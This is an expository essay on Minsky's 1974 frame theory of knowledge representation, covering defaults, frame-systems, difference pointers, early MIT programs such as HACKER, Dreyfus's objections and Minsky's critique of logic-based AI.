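# Minsky's Frames as a Theory of Thinking, Creativity and Non-Logical Reasoning

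## Frames, defaults and schemas: the basic ideas

A frame is a structure in memory that describes a typical situation, such as a living room or a child's birthday party, with places for the details of the actual case. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the idea and gave its best-known statement. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, proposed that a person who meets a new situation picks a frame from memory and changes its details until it fits. In a 2011 interview, *Representations of the mind, knowledge and thinking*, he explained the name by comparing frames to pictures in a box, which one can file away and bring back.

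Minsky meant frames as an account of common sense, of how people so quickly understand what is going on around them. Most theories of the time in psychology and artificial intelligence built thought out of small separate pieces, such as single associations or true statements. Minsky thought the pieces had to be larger and include advice on how to use them. He did not separate explaining human thinking from designing an intelligent machine, because neither field had theories good enough to make the separation useful. His proposal is therefore both a hypothesis about people and a sketch for a program, and it can succeed as one and fail as the other.

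### Walking into a room

A guest about to open the door of a hotel room she has never seen already expects, from the look of the door, a room and not a landscape. On Minsky's account, she has retrieved a room-frame before the door opens. The frame's top level holds what is true of every room of that kind, namely that it is roughly the inside of a box. Below that are the terminals, which are places for particulars, with one for the left wall, one for the far wall, one for the floor and so on. Later programmers called them slots. *Frames of Mind*, a short section of Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, compares a frame to an application form with blanks to fill in.

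A terminal can have markers, which are conditions that anything filling it must meet, such as being a person or an object of sufficient value. Markers and other similar knowledge help when sight alone is not enough. Something in the middle of the guest's view could be hanging on the far wall or standing halfway across the floor. The wall is the only plausible place for it if it looks like a clock, but something that looks like a person is almost certainly on the floor.

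A smaller frame, or subframe, usually fills a terminal. The far-wall terminal takes a wall-frame, and Minsky suggested that a typical wall-frame might have nine regions in a three-by-three grid, so that a picture can go at the top left without exact measurement. Walls can have windows, shelves or a fireplace, among other features, and each kind of room has its usual kinds of wall.

Most of the frame's terminals are filled before the guest looks. Each of these holds a default assignment, a value that stays until something better replaces it. She assumes the room has a ceiling, probably a plaster one. People constantly make such assumptions. Someone sitting across a table from a friend may see no part of the friend's chair and still assume it is there, and nobody doubts that a stranger's shoes have feet in them. In *Default Assumptions*, another section of the 1986 book, Minsky used the sentence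 "John threw a ball". The hearer imagines a ball of some vague size, colour and weight, perhaps based on one he owned long ago. He holds these details so weakly that he drops them as soon as he sees the real ball, without much surprise at having been wrong.

Minsky conjectured that long-term memory never stores a frame with an empty terminal, but his example of a birthday party is an exception. The party-frame has defaults for the cake, the games and the clothes, but none for the present, and he thought this gap makes a child who receives an invitation start worrying about what to buy. An empty terminal can thus be useful, since it marks a problem to solve.

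When the door opens, the guest takes in the room gradually, though she feels she sees it all at once. A good first landmark is the line where the floor meets the far wall, because in a normal room it is horizontal and below eye level, and the texture changes there. From its two ends she can find the vertical edges of the wall, and from those she can guess the room's size and shape, which may be enough to call up a more specific frame. A round shape high on the wall suggests a clock. If she never checks for numbers or hands, she will think she saw a clock but won't be able to describe it.

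If someone looking at a room cannot find the floor line, either it is not a normal room or something large is in the way. Minsky called the second kind of explanation an excuse, and it lets her keep the room frame. Similarly, a table with three visible legs is still a table if a chair hides the fourth, and a chair much too small to sit on is probably a toy. If no excuse works, she needs another frame, and the way the first one failed helps her choose it. For example, an object that has four legs and a level top but lacks the back expected of a chair suggests a bench or a table. She can carry over much of what she has noticed if the two frames share terminals. Minsky called a family of frames that share terminals a frame-system, and he thought it the more novel part of his proposal. If nothing in memory fits and the matter is important enough, she adapts the best frame she has found and keeps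 the result for next time.

Default assignment is the idea here with the most obvious support from studies of people. William Brewer and J. C. Treyens reported an experiment in 1981 in which people waited briefly in a psychology professor's office, then went to another room and had to recall what they had seen. According to a textbook summary, *False Memories of a Psychology Professor's Office*, many of them remembered books, a filing cabinet, a telephone or a coffee cup, none of which had been there. A typical office has all of these, so a frame full of defaults would produce these mistakes, but so would any theory in which people carry a general idea of an office. Because the experiment tested recall, it doesn't show whether people filled in the missing objects while they sat in the office or only when someone asked.

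### Bartlett, Kuhn and a robot that could see

In the 1974 memo, Minsky called the basic idea, that memory works with stereotypes, "not particularly original" and placed it in the tradition of the psychologist Frederic Bartlett and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He recalled in *The Frame Idea*, also from the 1986 book, that frames came to him in the early 1970s while he was trying to make a robot that could see. A robot that analyses every scene from scratch has far too much to do. Looking back, he thought the idea "rather obvious" and perhaps already implicit in Bartlett.

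In *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, interpret this as an unconscious structure that the mind forms from many particular cases and then applies to each new one. Bartlett asked English readers to retell a Native American ghost story and found that they altered the parts that made no sense to them. Their errors tended to make the material more regular and conventional. He thought skill worked the same way. A good tennis player can return a ball from a spot where she has never hit one before, so what she has learned cannot be a set of fixed movements.

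In his general statements, Bartlett held that each new experience is absorbed into the schema and leaves no record of its own. Brewer and Nakamura pointed out that people could then never remember an unusual detail, such as that the typewriter in a certain office was an Underwood, yet they do remember such details, as Bartlett's own data showed. Terminals offer a solution. If memory keeps a copy of the frame with its terminals filled in, the typewriter terminal can hold the Underwood while default values fill the terminals for things the person didn't look at. The psychologists David Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony made a proposal of this kind in 1977. A second problem was harder to solve. According to the commentary *Bartlett, Functionalism, and Modern Schema Theories*, Bartlett gave no mechanism for forming a schema from single episodes, and Minsky inherited that question largely unanswered.

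American reviewers in the 1930s thought little of Bartlett's *Remembering*, and by the time he died his leading students in England considered the schema theory a failure. In 1975, half a dozen papers in psychology, linguistics and artificial intelligence revived it, all citing Bartlett. Brewer and Nakamura attribute the coincidence to Minsky's paper, which had circulated widely in draft. Here, "schema" is the psychologists' general term and "frame" is Minsky's version, which has terminals, markers and defaults.

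Minsky took from Kuhn the view that new ideas are often new ways of describing old things. Kuhn held that scientists normally work within an established scheme, a paradigm, and that major changes come when a new scheme replaces it. For example, Aristotle saw a swinging stone as a body struggling to fall, while Galileo saw it as a pendulum. Minsky thought the same thing happens on a small scale in everyday thinking, whenever a person's usual frames stop working and they have to put together a new one.

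### Reasoning without a guarantee

In a valid deduction, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. For example, all jockeys are human and all humans need sleep, so all jockeys need sleep. In the kinds of reasoning that frames are meant to explain, the conclusion can be false even when the premises are true. Three of these kinds matter most here.

One kind of non-logical reasoning is assuming the typical, as with the plaster ceiling. The guest holds that conclusion only until he looks up and sees the actual ceiling. Another is arguing from likeness, where a person treats a new case as she treated a similar old one. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, Minsky attributed most commonsense reasoning to this and kept logic for special adult purposes, mainly summarising what one has already found out. The last is changing viewpoint. A mechanic with a dead car battery may think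 of the generator as a coil moving in a magnetic field, and then as a wheel that a belt has to turn. If a wire fails to carry current in the electrical description, she looks for a loose bolt in the mechanical one, though she has not deduced that a bolt is loose.

Reasoning with frames can resemble logic closely enough to fool the person doing it. When one frame is fitted inside another, the inner frame takes on the properties of the outer one, so a person can get from "all A's are B's" and "all B's are C's" to "all A's are C's" without using a rule of inference. Minsky noticed that the same operation works just as smoothly with "most" in place of "all", where it can give a wrong answer. Most jockeys are adults, and most adults weigh more than 55 kilograms, but most jockeys do not. Someone who puts a jockey where a frame calls for an adult will also assume the default adult weight. Minsky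 expected people to make this mistake.

A machine can also reason in these unguaranteed ways, even though every step it takes follows a strict rule. In *Must Machines Be Logical?* Minsky recalled Edgar Allan Poe's argument that a famous chess-playing "machine" had to be a fraud because it sometimes lost, whereas a real machine would be perfectly logical. Poe had confused how a machine's parts work with how the whole behaves. A program can follow its instructions exactly and still guess that the ball is red. Minsky and the logicians disagreed for years about whether logic itself could be extended to cover such guesses.

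### Five questions for any such theory

The hotel guest example is easy to follow but hard to turn into a program. In an "Apology" near the start of the memo, Minsky admitted that he wrote about markers and assignments as though it were obvious how they attach to a frame, when it is not. Readers complained that the memo was vague. Minsky replied in *The Frame Idea* that with any less detail people would have ignored the essay, and with more they might have tested it, found it inadequate and never added ideas of their own. He may be right about why the essay caught on, but this makes the popularity of frames weak evidence for the theory. A better test is whether someone has described a mechanism completely enough to program it, and five questions help to apply that test.

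1. What does the system store? "Knowledge about rooms" is no answer. Nine regions on a wall, each with a list of the things that may go there, is the beginning of one.

2. How does it find the right structure? The guest had the corridor and the door to help her. A program with a single frame has no choice to make, while one with a hundred thousand may spend all its time choosing, so a success with the first kind says little about the second.

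3. How does the structure change while thinking goes on? Filling in a blank is the simplest change. Swapping one frame for another without losing what one has already learned is a good deal harder.

4. How does a new structure come about? Minsky's suggestion was to join two or more old frames and repair whatever goes wrong. He added that where a problem is radically different from earlier ones, nobody should expect any theory of learning to work well.

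5. What did the programmer supply by hand? If she wrote the room-frame, chose its defaults and listed the excuses, then much of the program's good sense about rooms is hers.

The first four questions condense a list in the 1974 memo, where Minsky asked how a thinker selects a frame, elaborates it, replaces it, copes when none will do, and decides what to keep afterwards. The fifth concerns the people who build programs, and a large answer to it need not count against a program, because people also get most of their frames ready-made. Minsky's mechanic, for example, got the division of an engine into ignition, cooling and transmission from books, teachers and the words of the trade. But a program that only uses the frames its programmer wrote has not shown where frames come from, which Bartlett also left unexplained.

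The question about new structures is also a question about creativity. As a starting definition, an idea is creative if it is new to whoever has it and worth having. By that standard, a schoolgirl who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles has been creative, although the Greeks discovered this first. The definition suits Minsky, who listed creativity as a "myth" in his glossary, by which he meant that people's new ideas don't come from a special form of thought. Both halves of the definition are disputed by people who build idea-producing programs and by people who criticise them. Some require an idea to be new to the world, not only to the thinker. Someone must also judge whether an idea is worth having, and for programs this has often been the programmer, who reads through the output and picks out the good ideas.

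## Minsky's 1974 memo: thinking as movement between linked frames

When the hotel guest walks from the doorway into the room, every wall appears to change shape as she moves. If she had only one frame for the room, she would have to analyse the scene again at each step. Minsky's solution was the frame-system, a set of frames that describe the same thing from different positions, with links that represent the movements between those positions. The frames share terminals, which he called the critical point, because what a person learns from one position then stays available at the others.

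### Walking round a cube

Minsky's first example is a cube with a different decoration on each upright face. The viewer sees face A on the left and face B on the right. When she moves to the right, A disappears, B becomes the left-hand face, and face C comes into view. If she started again from nothing, she would lose what she knew about A and have to work out B again as well as C.

A frame-system saves most of this work. Her first cube-frame has A in its left-face terminal and B in its right-face terminal. When she moves, she switches to a second cube-frame and puts her existing description of B into its left-face terminal. She puts A into an extra terminal for a face she can't see, in case she needs it later. That leaves only C to look at. Once she has described C, she can store it in an extra terminal of the first frame, again for a face she can't see. If she then steps back to the left,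 she recovers the first view without any visual work and still knows what C looks like.

| Viewer's position | Left face | Right face | Out of sight but kept | New work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | nothing | A and B |
| After moving right | B | C | A | C |
| After moving back | A | B | C | none |

In the diagram for this example, Minsky drew three frames, 45 degrees apart, with a common set of terminals. Relations recorded on the common set, such as which face is opposite which, can hold from every position. Together, the views therefore contain some knowledge of the solid object, although each one is flat. Minsky supposed that people keep a great many such systems in memory, rather than building one whenever they look at a box. He thought some were for particular important objects and others for basic shapes, which people combine to deal with new objects.

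The terminals can also hold advice. The markers he suggested for face C include that it should lie in the right middle of the view and share an edge and a background colour with B. If C is not visible, the viewer should consider moving right. If she finds nothing suitable, she should consider the frame for a box lying on its side. So the frame includes instructions for looking and a first guess at what to do if the frame turns out to be wrong.

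Minsky used shared terminals to explain why seeing feels continuous. A person would be shocked to shut a door, open it again and find a different room. Normally, most of what she has assigned to terminals survives each small movement, and he thought this makes the world feel steady. The same links between frames let her imagine a movement without making it. In his view, seeing and imagining both assign values to terminals, and seeing is more vivid only because its values are harder to change. If she tries to believe that the white wall in front of her is green, she soon sees it as white again, but she can keep an imagined wall green.

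The cube, the part of the memo that comes nearest to a program, is an easy case. The simplest way to extend the scheme to a room is to pass the name of the viewer's movement down from the room-frame to everything in it, so that when she moves right, the picture on the wall undergoes the same change as the wall. Minsky saw that this has a serious bug. If she walks forward close to the left wall, the things on that wall sweep past her, the far wall gets nearer, and the things on the right wall shift a little the other way. One name cannot cover all three changes. Things in a room can also hide parts of each other, whereas a face of a cube disappears as a whole. Minsky sketched two remedies: special frames for familiar groups, such as a chair at a table, and a general grid of places around the viewer. He wrote that he did not like the grid very much but that something of the kind seemed necessary.

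### The wolf, the lamb and the trader

A frame-system can also represent changes in the world while the viewer stays put. Minsky took an example from the linguist Wallace Chafe, a fable in which a wolf wants an excuse to eat a lamb that is drinking from a river. The wolf accuses the lamb of muddying his water, though he is standing upstream. To see that he is lying, the reader must know that mud does not travel upstream.

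One could write this knowledge as the rule that if place A is upstream of place B and the water is muddy at A, it will later be muddy at B. Minsky thought an adequate definition of "upstream" would need much more, such as the fact that a current doesn't usually change the order of the things it carries. He used pictures instead. In the first frame the wolf is on the left and the lamb on the right, and the river between and around them consists of three slices of water, S1, S2 and S3. The slices move from left to right, and each is visible only when it is directly beside one of the animals. Suppose the lamb stirs mud into S3. In the next frame S3 has moved further right, away from the wolf and out of sight, like face A of the cube after the viewer moves. Adding frames in between never puts the mud beside the wolf, so he has no grounds for complaint.

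No step in this applies a rule about mud, but the order of the pictures still reflects the knowledge that rivers flow one way. Minsky conceded that one might call the method a form of logic. It appealed to him because a mind that already needs such machinery for moving around a room could reuse it for time and cause. He could not say whether the reader infers that stirring puts mud in the water or has mud as the default for stirred water.

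Minsky thought that a pair of frames, one for before and one for after, could represent almost any event to a first approximation. In a trade, for example, A has X and B has Y in the first frame, and B has X and A has Y in the second. This covers only a small part of what "trade" means, because trading depends on law, trust and convention, and usually each side wants both things and has to compromise. Trading also involves tactics. To make B want X more, A can offer more for Y, explain why X is so good, disparage the competition, or let B think that somebody else wants X.

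The tactics show a weakness of the scheme. They concern the change from the frame before the trade to the one after it, and a pair of frames has no place for information about the change. Minsky admitted this limitation: "Pointing to a pair is not the same as describing their differences." Someone looking for a way to get Y would like to find trade under "ways of getting things", but if all she has is a large stock of before-and-after pairs, she has to compare the two halves of each to discover what it is good for. Minsky suggested labelling the terminals that change, or adding a description of the change at the top of the system, and said that something of the sort would eventually be needed.

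Minsky connected this limit to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's view that children can carry out operations in their heads for years before they can reason about those operations. Moving from frame to frame would correspond to the earlier stage. Reasoning about the moves usually develops only in the second decade of life, and Minsky wrote that he had no idea what part frames might play in it.

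Understanding a story requires the same kind of movement between frames. In one that Eugene Charniak studied in a 1972 thesis, Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party. She wonders if he would like a kite, then goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Readers understand at once that she can't afford the present, although neither "present" nor "money" occurs in the story. Minsky proposed that the terminals of the party-frame are the questions a guest has to answer, including whether the host will like the present and where the money will come from. Jane's thought about the kite matches the first of these questions. Shaking the piggy bank matches the second, once the reader has used a piggy-bank frame to connect the bank with money. Minsky wondered whether the world is regular enough for people to have such questions ready in advance, and thought the answer was mixed.

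### When a frame fails

Any frame will sometimes be the wrong one. Minsky listed four things a thinker can do when that happens, and thought all of them vital.

A person whose frame doesn't fit can use simple matching to look for another with terminals for as much as possible of what she has already noticed, beginning with what matters most. If losing a piece of information would be worse than leaving some other terminal empty, the new frame should have a place for that piece. Suppose a listener takes a story to be about people and then meets a talking wolf. His frame has no place for an animal, so he tries an animal-story frame. He can keep the setting and the main event where they are if the two frames share those terminals. If most of what he has heard doesn't carry over, he must try yet another frame, build a new one, or give up and forget. Minsky suspected that most people give up on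 radically new kinds of story.

She can also excuse the misfit. Besides the hidden table leg and the toy chair, Minsky mentioned parts that have broken off and parts that do the usual job in an unusual way, such as a single strong post with a good base in place of four legs. Scott Fahlman, then a graduate student whose text Minsky included in the memo, developed this idea. In his scheme a frame lists the ways a thing may depart from it and grades each as trivial, serious or fatal. If a cow is purple, perhaps someone has painted it. But if the discrepancy suggests a different frame, Fahlman's program would try that frame first and use the excuse only if the new frame was no better. How much it checked would depend on what is at stake. Fahlman needs only a glance to be convinced that his desk is still in his office, but he would inspect a unicorn very closely.

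Another resource, which Minsky developed at greatest length, is advice stored with the frame. He borrowed the mechanism from a 1970 thesis by Patrick Winston. Each frame has pointers to other frames, and each pointer is labeled with a difference. When an object lacks a chair's back, the complaint is "too few backs", and a pointer with that label leads from the chair-frame to the table or the bench. Winston called the structure a similarity network. He suggested a machine could add pointers in idle moments by comparing the descriptions it holds. Minsky added that every failed match produces such a comparison anyway, so the network could grow through ordinary use.

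Minsky then asked whether the network of pointers would grow too large. With N frames and K kinds of difference, there could be as many as K × N² pointers, and for ten million frames N² alone is 10¹⁴. He answered that a lifetime doesn't have enough seconds to fill such a network. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person who stored a new pointer every second would end with about 250 for each frame, or one in forty thousand of the possible pairs. Most of the missing pointers would be useless, because they would join things as different as a teapot and a thunderstorm. Minsky thought the real danger was having too few pointers, because a thinker facing a new problem may not have the one she needs.

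Minsky explained his remedy by analogy with roads. Houses share streets and towns share main routes, so no one has to build a road between every pair of houses, and a traveller between two small places goes through larger ones. Similarly, no airline flew direct from New Haven to San Jose, because passengers could use the main route between New York and San Francisco. He expected memory to develop similar centres, which he called capitals. A frame that a child learns early tends to become one, because each successful use adds another pointer to it. A typical chair might serve as the capital of "chair-land", from which one reaches rocking chairs and bar stools. A cluster can have several capitals, so its members need not all share any one feature. He thought this explained why people know what a chair or a game is without being able to define it.

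When nothing else works, she has to abandon the frame. Minsky required that she first sum up what went wrong, to help whatever process comes next.

### The car generator

Each change of frame so far has followed a change in the world or a mistake, but people also change frames on purpose to solve a problem. Minsky's main example is the mechanic with the dead car battery. She sees the generator, which charges the battery while the engine runs, both as a rotor that a belt turns and as a coil in a magnetic field. The mechanical description leads her to ask whether the belt is whole and tight, the cable to the battery is intact, and the bolts are firm. In the electrical description, the car's whole metal body, which is large and complicated mechanically, is simply one of the two connections to the battery.

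The two frame-systems share some terminals, since the rotor and the coil are the same object. She gets from a dead wire to a loose bolt by the rule that electricity generally flows where metal parts are firmly attached. She has to finish in the mechanical frame, because she can only make mechanical repairs. She also needs a visual frame to guide her hand to the bolt.

Minsky divided knowledge among linked frames, rather than putting it all in one, because he believed that nobody can cope with many details at once. He thought that whenever people solve a problem, they work in a small context at each moment, and that the skill lies in finding or constructing these contexts. Something must join the contexts, but it may be quite simple, perhaps another frame whose terminals point to the electrical, mechanical and visual frames, with notes on when to use each. As evidence that people have no grand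 overall view, he pointed out that when a fault comes from three or more interacting parts, a mechanic usually finds it, if at all, only after replacing many working parts.

The example explains how someone uses two views that she already has. It depends on the rule that connects current with firm attachment, which a mechanic learns from other people. The first person to see that two different descriptions fit the same thing has a harder task. Minsky mentioned the two early forms of quantum mechanics, one by Werner Heisenberg and one by Erwin Schrödinger, which looked entirely different. To show that they were mathematically identical, the mathematician John von Neumann had to describe both from a third point of view. Minsky did not say how to find such a point of view. He asked whether there are general methods for constructing adequate frames and answered "both yes and no".

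### Making a new frame

In Minsky's account, people make a new frame by joining old ones and repairing the result. He thought they notice its requirements one at a time, as faults in something that already half works, rather than listing them all before designing the frame. He drew on his colleague Seymour Papert's view that debugging, or finding and correcting faults in one's own procedures, is a skill with its own techniques. A person first puts together procedures that achieve the separate goals. If something goes wrong, they try to describe the fault as a particular kind of clash between two of the procedures, apply a repair that has worked on that kind of clash before, and remember what happened.

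Two programs at MIT already worked somewhat like this. Sussman's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), described HACKER, a program that kept a library of procedures, each filed under the kind of problem it solved. If none of them fitted, HACKER wrote a new one, and it could generalise the result and add it to the library. Earlier the same year, Sussman's *Progress Report* (1973) had explained how this worked in a simulated world of blocks on a table, with a hand that lifts one block at a time. HACKER began with one short procedure for putting one block on another. It simply made the move, though an attached comment listed the move's requirements, including that nothing is on top of the block to be lifted.

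Suppose the task is to put block A on block B while block C is sitting on A. The move fails with an error message about an unsatisfied requirement. HACKER checks the comment, finds that A is not clear, and inserts a step into the procedure to meet the requirements first. It has no way of clearing a block, but it does have a definition of a clear block, which is one with nothing on it. From this it builds a new procedure that takes each thing on the block and puts it somewhere else. HACKER picks the table for C, uses its own corrected procedure to move it there, and then puts A on B. The new clearing procedure is general, so it would also work unchanged if other blocks were stacked on C.

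This is a case of a program making something that its author did not write. But the comment in the starting procedure already listed the requirement that the move had violated, so finding the fault meant checking a list. Sussman also supplied the definitions and a "bag of tricks" for writing code, and he hoped that about fifty tricks would cover nearly all knowledge of programming. A harder task in the same report was to make room on a crowded block, which has several strategies, none sure to work. He described how HACKER should learn to push a block into a corner at the start instead of moving it twice, but he had not yet coded the debugging knowledge for it.

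The other program, MYCROFT, came from Goldstein's thesis on turtle programs, short programs that draw by steering a pointer around. In *Understanding Simple Picture Programs*, Goldstein argued that debugging a turtle program requires a description of what it is meant to draw. According to *The Evolution of Procedural Knowledge*, MYCROFT corrected programs by removing violations of a model of the intended result. Here too, a person had to supply the standard for detecting errors.

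Both programs support the claim that repairing a rough attempt is a good way to make new procedures, at least in small worlds with clear errors. Neither program joined two frames, a task in which a poor fit may produce no error message to start repairing from. Minsky said that his theory began to show its limits at this point, because building a new description from parts of old ones is a complicated process that frames could explain, if at all, only by "an intricate bootstrapping".

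Minsky also doubted that the unconscious mind does anything grander. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had described ideas that came to him suddenly after conscious work and a much longer period of unconscious work. Minsky read him as saying that the unconscious tries out combinations of the material that conscious work has prepared until one passes some test. He thought this was probably fast, shallow exploration that leaves no record, which would be enough to make its results surprising. He left open how complicated the test must be.

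### What search is for

Programs of the time solved problems largely by search, trying many possible steps and keeping those that led towards the goal, so researchers looked for ways to search less. Minsky proposed that a thinker should instead use search to understand the problem better and find a description in which it is easier to solve. A failed attempt is then worth making if it improves the next description.

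A chess program looks ahead, gives each position it reaches a number, and combines the numbers to score the move that led there. From a low score, the program can determine that the move is bad but not why, so it goes on to examine other moves that are bad for the same reason. Minsky wanted the program to pass back a short description instead. If an enemy knight lands on a square from which it gives check and also attacks a rook, the program should return a filled-in "fork" frame. The frame could include a recommendation, such as looking for an earlier move that would have added another defender to that square. He foresaw that a summary of summaries might grow as large as the search itself, and suggested keeping the main features at the top of the frame and consulting the details only when necessary. The proposal is part of his broader argument against using numbers as a material for thought.

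It also fits the rest of the memo well, since the difference pointers depend on failures that produce useful descriptions. But it needs a stock of frames like the fork. Chess players have named many such patterns over several centuries. In a field without such named patterns, the program would have to invent the descriptions as well as use them.

### What Minsky left open

In the "Apology" near the start of the memo, Minsky admitted that he had not explained how markers attach to frames. He also wrote that he often proposed structures without the processes that would use them, sometimes gave only the properties a structure ought to have, and was "pretending to have a unified, coherent theory". These gaps are clear in the later sections.

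- **Where terminals come from.** If terminals are questions, something must decide which questions a frame contains. He put this outside the scope of the paper, though he thought that it shapes a person's whole intellectual style.
- **The order of work.** A program could look briefly at every terminal first or fill the most important one completely. Neither is always best, and an unexpected event has to be able to interrupt.
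- **Who is in charge.** If each frame controls its own filling-in, none of them knows enough about the overall goal. A central manager, on the other hand, cannot know enough about the details. He wanted an interpreter with access to both, and instructions at each terminal on how to fill it and how to report trouble.
- **How good a fit must be.** He rejected any fixed rule and referred the matter to the thinker's current goals, but the memo has no theory of goals.

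Fahlman's contribution fills part of the gap. He treated a frame as a packet of facts and small watching processes. When a program activates one packet, it also activates all the packets inside it, so the dog-frame brings in whatever is true of animals in general. A packet can cancel something it would otherwise inherit, as the platypus-frame must cancel the live birth associated with mammals. Some packets could exist only to modify others. "Statue of", attached to the cow-frame, would remove the movement and the beef and leave the shape. The scheme is clear enough to suggest a program. Minsky adopted it in place of his own plan, but wrote that it remained to be seen how to fill in the details and how well it would work.

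The last section of the memo argues that formal logic cannot account for this kind of thinking, a claim that logicians disputed. Hubert Dreyfus also criticized the memo, but not in defense of logic.

### Dreyfus: how does anyone pick the right frame?

Dreyfus (1929–2017), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a persistent critic of artificial intelligence, discussed frames in *From Micro-Worlds to Knowledge Representation*, the introduction to the 1979 edition of his book *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought frames improved on earlier work because people do encounter things in situations where they already have expectations. In his view, the philosopher Edmund Husserl had proposed much the same structure decades before and had run into the same trouble.

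A frame helps only someone who knows what situation she is in. A program with its party-frame active can ignore most of what it knows and attend to cakes and presents. But to activate that frame, it must first pick out, from everything that is going on, the facts that make this a party. If it uses another frame to do so, something has to select that frame too, and the problem repeats without end. Minsky's examples hide this difficulty because they begin after the frame has been chosen. The guest has already walked down a hotel corridor, and the first line of Jane's story mentions a birthday party.

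Difference pointers are a fairly good answer to the regress. With them, a program doesn't need the right frame at the start, only some frame and a way to detect what is wrong with it. People are nearly always in this position, since they come to each situation from another one. The number of frames isn't a fatal obstacle either. If each frame had ten useful pointers to different frames, seven steps could reach ten million frames.

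Minsky's memo explains less well how a program knows which mismatch matters when a frame fails to fit. Suppose an object doesn't match the chair frame because it lacks a back. It is also green, stands near a window and has a newspaper on it. "Too few backs" is a useful description of the failure because somebody has already decided that the parts of furniture matter here and newspapers do not. Minsky left this decision to the thinker's goals, which set the conditions that have to match, and he wanted the network to record only the differences relevant to those goals. Some of the understanding that Dreyfus asked about therefore depends on the goals, for which Minsky offers no mechanism. Fahlman went a little further by proposing that a striking feature, such as antlers, should carry its own information about how seriously to take it when the current frame doesn't include it. A program could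 then notice things it was not looking for, provided that somebody had listed them as striking.

Frames also have too few pointers between them. Capitals and clusters make it easy to get from one piece of furniture to another. It is much less clear what pointer would lead from a party to a medical emergency when a guest starts to choke, or how it would be labeled. The frames a person needs most urgently may be far from the one she is using, and she may never have moved between them before.

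Dreyfus discussed Minsky's chair example. He argued that legs and backs come in so many forms that people can recognise them as legs and backs only because they have already recognised a chair. This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because in the memo partial evidence suggests a frame, which then directs a closer look at the parts, so a doubtful leg and a doubtful chair can support each other. His other objection is harder to answer. Minsky had suggested that if an odd object fails as a chair by its shape, one might try the idea of "something one can sit on". Dreyfus replied that this doesn't distinguish a chair from a saddle, a throne or a toilet. People know the difference because they have bodies that get tired and have grown up where others use these things in different ways. Minsky could have given each such case its own marker or excuse, and presumably would have, but the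 disagreement is about whether the additions would ever end. Minsky could fairly say that a person's knowledge is finite too. Dreyfus thought that much of this knowledge doesn't consist of descriptions, so a longer list of them could never replace it.

If he was right, the objection applies to understanding that someone has to write down as descriptions. It leaves open whether a machine could acquire a sense of what is relevant another way, such as by training on examples.

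Dreyfus also thought that Minsky had misread Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, a physics student learns from solved problems and then sees a new problem as like one of them, often without being able to say in what respect. A difference pointer, however, needs a label that states the respect. If people really do judge likeness without such a label, a similarity network could still be a sound design for a program, but it would be a poor description of how the mechanic, or anyone else, moves from one frame to the next.

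## Minsky's case against logic and the logicians' answer

Unlike Dreyfus, Minsky and the logicians of artificial intelligence thought that written descriptions could hold what people know, but they disagreed about the form those descriptions should take. In "Criticism of the Logistic Approach", the last section of the 1974 memo, Minsky attacked every system that completely separates particular facts from general rules for drawing conclusions, a separation he traced back to Aristotle. Most such systems used first-order logic, the standard modern logic of "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if", but he thought that changing to another logic would not help.

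A typical program of this kind plans a trip to the airport. Its author writes axioms, or starting statements, such as "the car is in the garage" and "one does not go outside undressed", and the program searches for a proof that some series of actions will get the traveller there. Minsky had the impression that these programs work in simple cases and break down as the cases come closer to real life. He conceded that researchers face one of the difficulties whatever notation they use, because they have to find out what ordinary people know about cause, time and purpose, and in 1974 they knew far too little about it. He blamed the other difficulties on logic.

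### Crossing the road

A robot should not cross the road if a car is coming, but it can hardly ever prove that no car is coming. In PLANNER, a programming language from MIT, a programmer could have the robot make a limited attempt to prove that a car *is* coming, and cross if the attempt failed. Pure logic has no rule that turns a failed proof into a reason to act. More knowledge makes it even harder to prove that the road is clear. If the robot knows about blind driveways and racing drivers, it has to rule them out, and if it reads that intense fields bend light, it may have to consider whether a mad scientist has built an invisible car. "We need to represent 'usually'!" Minsky wrote. He thought that each fact needs further facts about when to use it, and that these might be the better part of knowledge.

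Advice about which conclusions are irrelevant is hard to add to a logistic system, because a new axiom can add conclusions but can't remove any, since the old proofs remain valid. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If a program draws a thousand pointless conclusions and its programmer adds axioms about which ones are irrelevant, the program will still draw all thousand and will also conclude that they are irrelevant. A mathematician can choose axioms that permit only the conclusions she wants because she doesn't plan to enlarge the system later, but a mind that keeps learning can't do this.

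The memo's best example is about when to stop applying a rule. People treat nearness as transitive: if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. On a straight road with 500 houses twenty metres apart, it is sensible to conclude that house 1 is near house 3. But after 498 uses of the rule, the conclusion is that house 1 is near house 500, almost ten kilometres away. One could invent five grades of nearness, so that two steps in grade one add up to a step in grade two, and the chain runs out after grade five. Minsky regarded this as a technical trick. He wanted to tell the program something about its own reasoning, such as not to use the rule more than about three times in a row without a good excuse. A logistic system has no place for such advice, because its axioms describe the world and its rules of inference are the same for every subject. He recalled a famous mathematician who was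 warned that one more step in his proof would lead to a paradox, and who answered that he would not take that step. In later essays Minsky attributed this restraint to censors, learned processes that suppress lines of thought known to go wrong.

Even with good axioms, the search for a proof grows quickly. If ten axioms can apply at each step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps, and if a hundred can apply, there are a trillion. Minsky saw no reason to expect logistic systems to avoid this problem as they were given more knowledge. He was not impressed by programs that solved hard puzzles, because their programmers had given them just enough information for each puzzle.

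Minsky's most radical argument was against requiring consistency. Logicians insist on it with good reason, since in standard logic a single contradiction proves everything. A program that believes both that a shop is open and that it is shut can therefore prove any statement. Minsky replied that no person is ever completely consistent, and that what matters is how one handles a conflict and learns from it. He suspected that consistent systems are too weak for thinking. Gödel's incompleteness theorem says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Minsky took this as a limitation that comes from enforcing consistency. Philosophers who used the theorem to argue that people can do things machines can't had needlessly assumed that a machine must be consistent.

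Minsky agreed that people use something like deduction, and he expected it to emerge from the matching and filling of frames. He objected to making deduction the basis of thought, because logic can settle whether a conclusion follows from some facts but not whether anyone should draw it.

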